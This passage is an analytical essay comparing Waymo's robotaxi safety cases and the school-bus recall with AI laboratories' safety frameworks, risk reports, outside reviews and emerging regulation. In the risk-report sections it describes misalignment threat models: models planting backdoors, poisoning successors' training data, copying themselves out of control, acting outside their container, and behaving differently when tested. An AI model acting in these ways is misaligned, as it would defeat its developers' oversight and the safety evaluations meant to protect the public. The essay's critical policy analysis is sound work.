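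Waymo's adjustment for location deals with part of this, but its benchmark still includes old cars and impaired drivers. The comparison therefore measures whether the streets are safer with Waymo's cars in place of average traffic. It doesn't show that the software drives better than a sober person in a new car, which is closer to the standard Waymo uses in its own collision avoidance tests. Still, only a very large flaw in the benchmark would erase an 85% difference, and outsiders can check much of the work because the underlying crash reports are public.

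Deaths are harder to assess. NHTSA put Waymo's total at 100 million miles in July 2025, growing by about two million a week. At that pace it would have reached roughly 240 million by the end of November 2026, and probably more because the fleet has grown. That is close to the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but their figure assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of vehicles that included an empty, stopped Waymo, and a person in another car was killed. The Waymo was plainly not to blame, but Koopman and Widen want safety statistics to include every crash because good driving includes avoiding other people's mistakes. If this crash is counted, the zero-death calculation no longer applies, and Waymo would need far more miles to establish its death rate.

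Outsiders can't tell from the road record how accurate the predictions behind Waymo's safety decisions were, because Waymo predicts the collision rate before each release but doesn't publish the prediction. If the result was 85% fewer serious crashes, a prediction of 90% would mean its method works quite well, while a prediction of 50% would mean Waymo was lucky or very cautious.

### The school buses

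American drivers must generally stop for a school bus flashing its red lights. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains how this happened.

The software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and they drove past the bus. The feature had not caused this problem before the release.

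The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers identified the fault in October, and on 30 October its Field Safety Committee decided to send out a correction without waiting for the next regular release. All affected cars had it by 17 November. On 2 December, the Safety Board looked at the evidence, including how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided on a recall, which covered 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

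Other counts are higher. Austin's school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one Austin case, a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

The violations continued after the correction. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigators, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Human drivers also passed the bus, in five other vehicles.

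The November correction could not have prevented this, because the car did stop and a person gave it the wrong answer. The mistake happened about two months after Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD had approved its remote assistance practices. One mistake doesn't discredit an audit, but it does illustrate that following good procedures doesn't guarantee the right result.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. It replaced an investigation that had begun in October 2025. NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025. Most could fall in that period even if the weekly rate had dropped sharply, because the fault had been on the road for only about two months before the correction and the investigation continued for almost a year afterwards. Outsiders cannot work out the rate because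 NHTSA has kept the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has had no citations since March. The query could lead to a new recall, but it is not a finding that the correction failed.

The August release had to pass Waymo's criterion on traffic law before it reached the public. Either the test scenarios did not include this situation or the software's failures stayed within the target, and Waymo has not said which. The fault also arose where two criteria conflict, since one discourages cars from blocking traffic and the other requires them to obey the law. Testing against each criterion separately could easily miss the conflict.

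Waymo's record is somewhat better on the field safety criterion. Its own monitoring detected the first event, and it corrected every car within eight weeks, which is much faster than an ordinary recall. But at two million miles a week, the fleet drove about 16 million miles in those eight weeks, and Waymo's chronology lists no restriction on service during that time. Austin's school district asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school, and Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, wrote to ask whether it had done so.

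Waymo has been more cautious with some later faults. In 2026, NHTSA recorded two recalls, one because the cars might drive into standing water on faster roads and the other because they might enter closed construction zones on freeways. In both cases Waymo limited where or when the cars could drive while it worked on a permanent remedy.

### Compulsory safety cases

Regulators began to require safety cases while these investigations were under way. On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that require companies to submit a safety case, among other things, to run cars without a driver. The DMV, which issues the permits, judges whether the safety case is good enough. This is a considerable change from federal self-certification, because a public agency sees the argument before it decides whether to issue a permit.

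The public will probably see much less. The DMV publishes collision reports, but companies can claim that parts of their applications are trade secrets. Waymo went to court over this in 2022 and won an order that stopped the DMV from releasing some details of Waymo's safety practices. A safety case with its evidence attached would contain far more such material.

On 24 June 2026, the United Nations forum on vehicle regulations adopted two instruments for automated driving systems. Both build on the audit in UN Regulation No. 157 and extend beyond motorway lane-keeping to fully driverless vehicles. Manufacturers must have a safety management system and a safety case, and must monitor their vehicles in service. The two instruments have largely the same technical requirements but different legal effects.

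| | UN Regulation No. 185 | Global Technical Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Who decides before sale | An approval authority | Whoever decides under national law, which in a self-certifying country is the maker |
| Effect abroad | Countries applying the regulation accept each other's approvals | No mutual recognition |
| Duty on governments | Each chooses whether to apply it | Those that vote for it must start the process of considering it for national law |

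The United States belongs only to the 1998 Agreement, so the Global Technical Regulation has no force there unless NHTSA turns it into a federal standard. That could be difficult, because American law requires vehicle standards to be stated in objective terms so that a maker can know whether it complies. A maker can easily certify that a car stops within a certain distance, but would find it much harder to certify that an argument is convincing. Type approval avoids this problem because the authority makes that judgment itself.

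Congress could settle the matter with the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, which would require makers to develop a safety case and make it available to regulators, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. Waymo made a similar proposal in 2021, and an industry group that represents it has lobbied for the bill. Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objected in Smart Cities Dive that the draft did not require companies to submit their safety cases routinely. In testimony to the House, Brooks (2026) added that it would allow commercial deployment without "even minimal safety evaluation by federal authorities".

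Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that the bill would also override state laws on automated vehicles. Depending on the final wording, it could replace California's review before launch with a document that federal officials might never read, leaving driverless cars in the state under less scrutiny than they are now.

A House panel advanced the bill by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, but PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood* still listed it in committee in August. A separate transport bill, with rules for driverless commercial vehicles, cleared its committee by 62 votes to 2 in May, according to Holland & Knight (2026). No federal law or rule requiring a safety case for robotaxis appears to have taken effect by December 2026. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will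 lapse.

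## How AI laboratories' safety frameworks compare

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of an AI safety framework in 2023. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published a framework, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model counts as "High" in the first area if it could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon. OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing such a model. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) similarly sets capability levels at which a model could do severe harm unless the company adds protections.

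Anthropic's policy was stricter at first. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts that the company committed to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic gave up that unconditional promise in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations come close to requiring a safety case. At each capability threshold, a developer "should make a strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe. But Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its promise to hold back a model until it has such an argument applies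 only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors.

### How safety cases entered AI

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues proposed using safety cases for advanced AI in *Safety Cases* (2024). They described four kinds of argument a developer could make: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would prevent one, the model can be trusted although it is capable of harm, or credible AI advisers judge it safe. The first is the simplest, but it stops working once models become capable enough. In *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (2024), Buhl, Sett and colleagues argued that both laboratories and governments could use safety cases to make decisions.

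Safety engineers from older industries have since joined the discussion. In *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), Habli and colleagues call for an argument that covers the whole system in its setting, including the people who use it, and weighs safety alongside other ethical concerns. This is closer to Waymo's approach to its taxi service than to testing a model by itself.

The laboratories have mostly adopted safety cases under other names. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) argued that the risk from misaligned models (those that act against their developer's intentions) was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months.

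### A worked example: the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August looks much more like a finished safety case than anything Waymo has published. Its section on misalignment has eight numbered claims, several of them with subclaims, and a list of limitations. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critical commentary, sets out the core argument, which amounts to a sum:

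R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ

R is the expected catastrophic harm. For each type of misalignment, p is the probability that it exists, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. Anthropic adds up the harm from three types: known misalignment, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour across many situations, and unknown misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

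The claims use words instead of numbers. For example, Anthropic calls severe, widespread unknown misalignment "very unlikely", but says that safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent the resulting harm. That part of the argument therefore depends mainly on the low probability of such misalignment. Zvi accepts that the probability is low but rejects the claim about safeguards, because misalignment that nobody had detected would probably have got past them too.

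Adding up the claims gives a "very low" risk, which Anthropic raises to "low" because it may have made mistakes. The adjustment is sensible, but without numbers a reader can't tell how large it is.

Another claim is that the analysis covers enough of the ways things could go wrong. Anthropic lists eight, including a model planting backdoors in code, poisoning its successors' training data, and copying itself out of the company's control. Zvi objects that ruling out eight listed dangers is little evidence against unlisted ones. Waymo could use its road tests to look for gaps in its collision scenarios, but Anthropic has no comparable sample of catastrophes to check its list against.

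In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review as "relatively lightweight" and based only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but did neither. The Risk Report also contains a review by Claude, Anthropic's own AI model. Claude's review raised a concern about the evidence, according to Zvi, but a company's product can hardly review the company's argument independently.

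METR had much more access when it reviewed the section on automated research, which covers the danger that AI speeds up AI development. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

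### Thresholds and pass marks

The AI laboratories publish their capability thresholds, which mark when a danger has become serious enough to need safeguards. Waymo withholds its numerical targets, which are used to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The laboratories' frameworks mostly lack targets of this kind, so publishing thresholds doesn't show that they are more open than Waymo. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical post about the 2025 revision, complains that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify any level of assurance.

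The thresholds are also hard to apply. One of Anthropic's tests for automated research is whether AI has doubled the pace of progress. The policy gives the example of a normal year in which computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the pace would mean making two years' progress in one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic must also judge whether automation plausibly caused most of the acceleration, rather than other factors such as more staff or computers.

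This has led to uncertainty. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic announced in a filing to investors on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold, based on its rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

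Anthropic also reworded its thresholds for automated research and new biological weapons before the August report. Zvi expects laboratories to change a threshold when a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, and argues that this defeats the purpose of agreeing on rules in advance. I don't think every revision is suspicious, because early thresholds were bound to be crude. But Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, so readers need to check which version a given model passed.

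### The top claim and the evidence

The top-level claim in the car industry's safety cases is that the cars pose no unreasonable risk. Anthropic's claim is looser, because the company has to explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. It may also argue that its models add little to the danger already posed by other developers' models. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers, and a regulator would probably not be persuaded by a taxi company that defended its crash rate by pointing to a more dangerous competitor. If Anthropic's argument about other developers plays a major role in a decision, the report must be approved by the company's board and by the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

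The laboratories' evidence is also weaker. They rely on capability tests, attempts to break their own safeguards, monitoring of models in use, and sometimes the opinions of their staff. In an outside review, METR (2026) examined how Anthropic's February report used a staff survey to argue that its models could not automate research. METR found that the survey had too few respondents, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests, and it called the report's evidence "inadequate to establish this". A safety case is supposed to expose this kind of gap between a claim and its support.

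### Who approves, and who checks

At Anthropic, internal experts draft the risk report and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. OpenAI bases release decisions on reports about capabilities and safeguards, according to The Decoder. An internal advisory group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an analysis of the framework's latest version, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. These arrangements resemble Waymo's committee and Safety Board, and they share the weakness that the people who decide have a stake in launching.

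Outside checks differ more. TÜV SÜD audited how Waymo manages its safety case, whereas METR examined whether Anthropic's conclusions were right, and published its disagreements. That is the more useful kind of review for anyone who wants to know if a system is safe. (Anthropic's policy also provides for a roughly annual audit of whether it followed its own procedures, which is closer to TÜV SÜD's work.)

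Anthropic controls much of what METR can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and describe what was missing, so readers at least know how much was withheld.

Anthropic's rules on who may carry out a required review would satisfy much of Koopman's definition of independence. Reviewers must have relevant expertise and no financial interest in the company, and they must not depend entirely on companies like it for their income. However, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report is too heavily redacted for the public to judge. The trust can request a review at other times, but had not done so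 for the August report. The November announcement was about future models, so it is unclear whether it makes a review compulsory. Google DeepMind promises less, as the summary of its framework provides for outside involvement "where required or appropriate".

### After an incident

Anthropic's policy requires it to report noteworthy departures from the safeguards it has described. The August report disclosed a serious one, in which filters meant to block help with biological weapons were off for eleven months in conversations with contractors, covering 133 million exchanges (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic also downgraded its February verdict. The disclosure is to Anthropic's credit, particularly after Cruise, but it also means that an earlier published assessment was too favourable.

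It is harder for outsiders to get answers. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents involving its models in July 2026, the congressman Greg Casar sent the company questions. Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and complained that Anthropic had not released the logs. The company had also not said how often in the past year an internal model had acted outside its authorised container, the restricted environment meant to confine it. That number would be roughly the closest equivalent AI has to a crash rate. For robotaxis, outsiders can consult public crash reports instead of relying on a company's willingness to answer questions.

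### Where the analogy holds

Missy Cummings, an engineer and former NHTSA safety adviser, compared driverless cars with language models in *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* (IEEE Spectrum, 2023). She argued that both make statistical guesses without understanding the situation, so their mistakes are hard to predict. She also warned that companies have to keep maintaining such systems after release. Waymo's school bus fault supports that point, because an ordinary software update introduced it.

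The two industries also release their systems in similar ways. Waymo uses trained operators and mileage caps before it expands a service, and AI laboratories often try a model internally or with selected customers before a general release. In both industries a safety argument can go out of date within weeks. Waymo reviews each software release, while Anthropic writes risk reports on a schedule and separately analyses models that are significantly more capable. A smaller update could therefore change a model's behaviour without prompting a new risk report.

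### Where it breaks down

Waymo's best evidence is a count of crashes, and AI laboratories cannot produce an equivalent for catastrophes. Suppose the public would accept at most a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe each year. By the 3/r rule used for test miles, showing with 95% confidence that the risk was below that level would take about 300 years without a catastrophe. Laboratories can count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get around their filters, but nobody knows how many of those correspond to one disaster. Most of these harms also lack a benchmark equivalent to the human driver.

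In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2023), the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf borrowed the concept of an operational design domain from driverless cars. She argued that general-purpose models lack such a boundary and have so many possible uses that their risks are intractable to evaluate. A laboratory can reduce this problem by making a narrower safety case for, say, a coding assistant with limited permissions, but that case would not cover the same model after someone had stolen it or given it broader access.

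People also misuse models deliberately. An attacker can try thousands of prompts and share the one that works, so a safeguard's past success rate is a poor guide to its future one. Low sun can make a car's camera fail, but only by chance. Waymo faces attackers too, and has a cybersecurity criterion for them, but most of its safety case concerns people who are not trying to cause a crash.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, and Anthropic's policy acknowledges that they may increasingly be able to manipulate testing. Good test results could therefore be weak evidence of safety when an advanced model is dangerous. Waymo can check its simulator against a track because there is no comparable reason for the car's software to perform well only during tests.

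AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued in *AI companies are unlikely to make high-assurance safety cases if timelines are short* (2025) that companies would probably neither finish such cases in time nor stop work until they had. Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause fits the second prediction.

### From voluntary to required

Governments have begun to turn parts of these frameworks into rules. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to explain how its practices align with California's law and the EU's code. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation.

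California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their assessment of catastrophic risks. They must notify the state of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days. But they don't have to convince a state agency that the assessment is sound before releasing the model.

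The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to a safety case. Signing is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act are law. Companies that sign the safety chapter must send the EU's AI Office a report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that reasoning would no longer hold. In most cases they must also use independent evaluators. The AI Office can demand information and intervene, but unlike the European authorities that approve cars, it does not approve models in advance.

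The White House accord of September 2026 is less demanding. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe it in *AISN #83* as a set of voluntary commitments by six American companies, and Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as a continuation of self-regulation. In December the companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, and to set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

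| | Publication | Argument for safety | Outside approval before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Framework and a report on each new frontier model | Summary of the risk assessment, but no full safety case | No |
| EU code of practice | Summaries, where needed to manage risks | Yes, sent to the AI Office | No |
| White House accord | A roadmap for safety controls | Not among the agreed deadlines | No |

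California regulates robotaxi companies more strictly than AI laboratories, because a robotaxi company has to wait for a permit, while a laboratory can publish its own assessment and release the model.

Anthropic favours a stronger system, as Waymo did in Australia. According to its policy, it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether their arguments are good enough. In November its chief executive proposed principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and government power to block risky training, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026).
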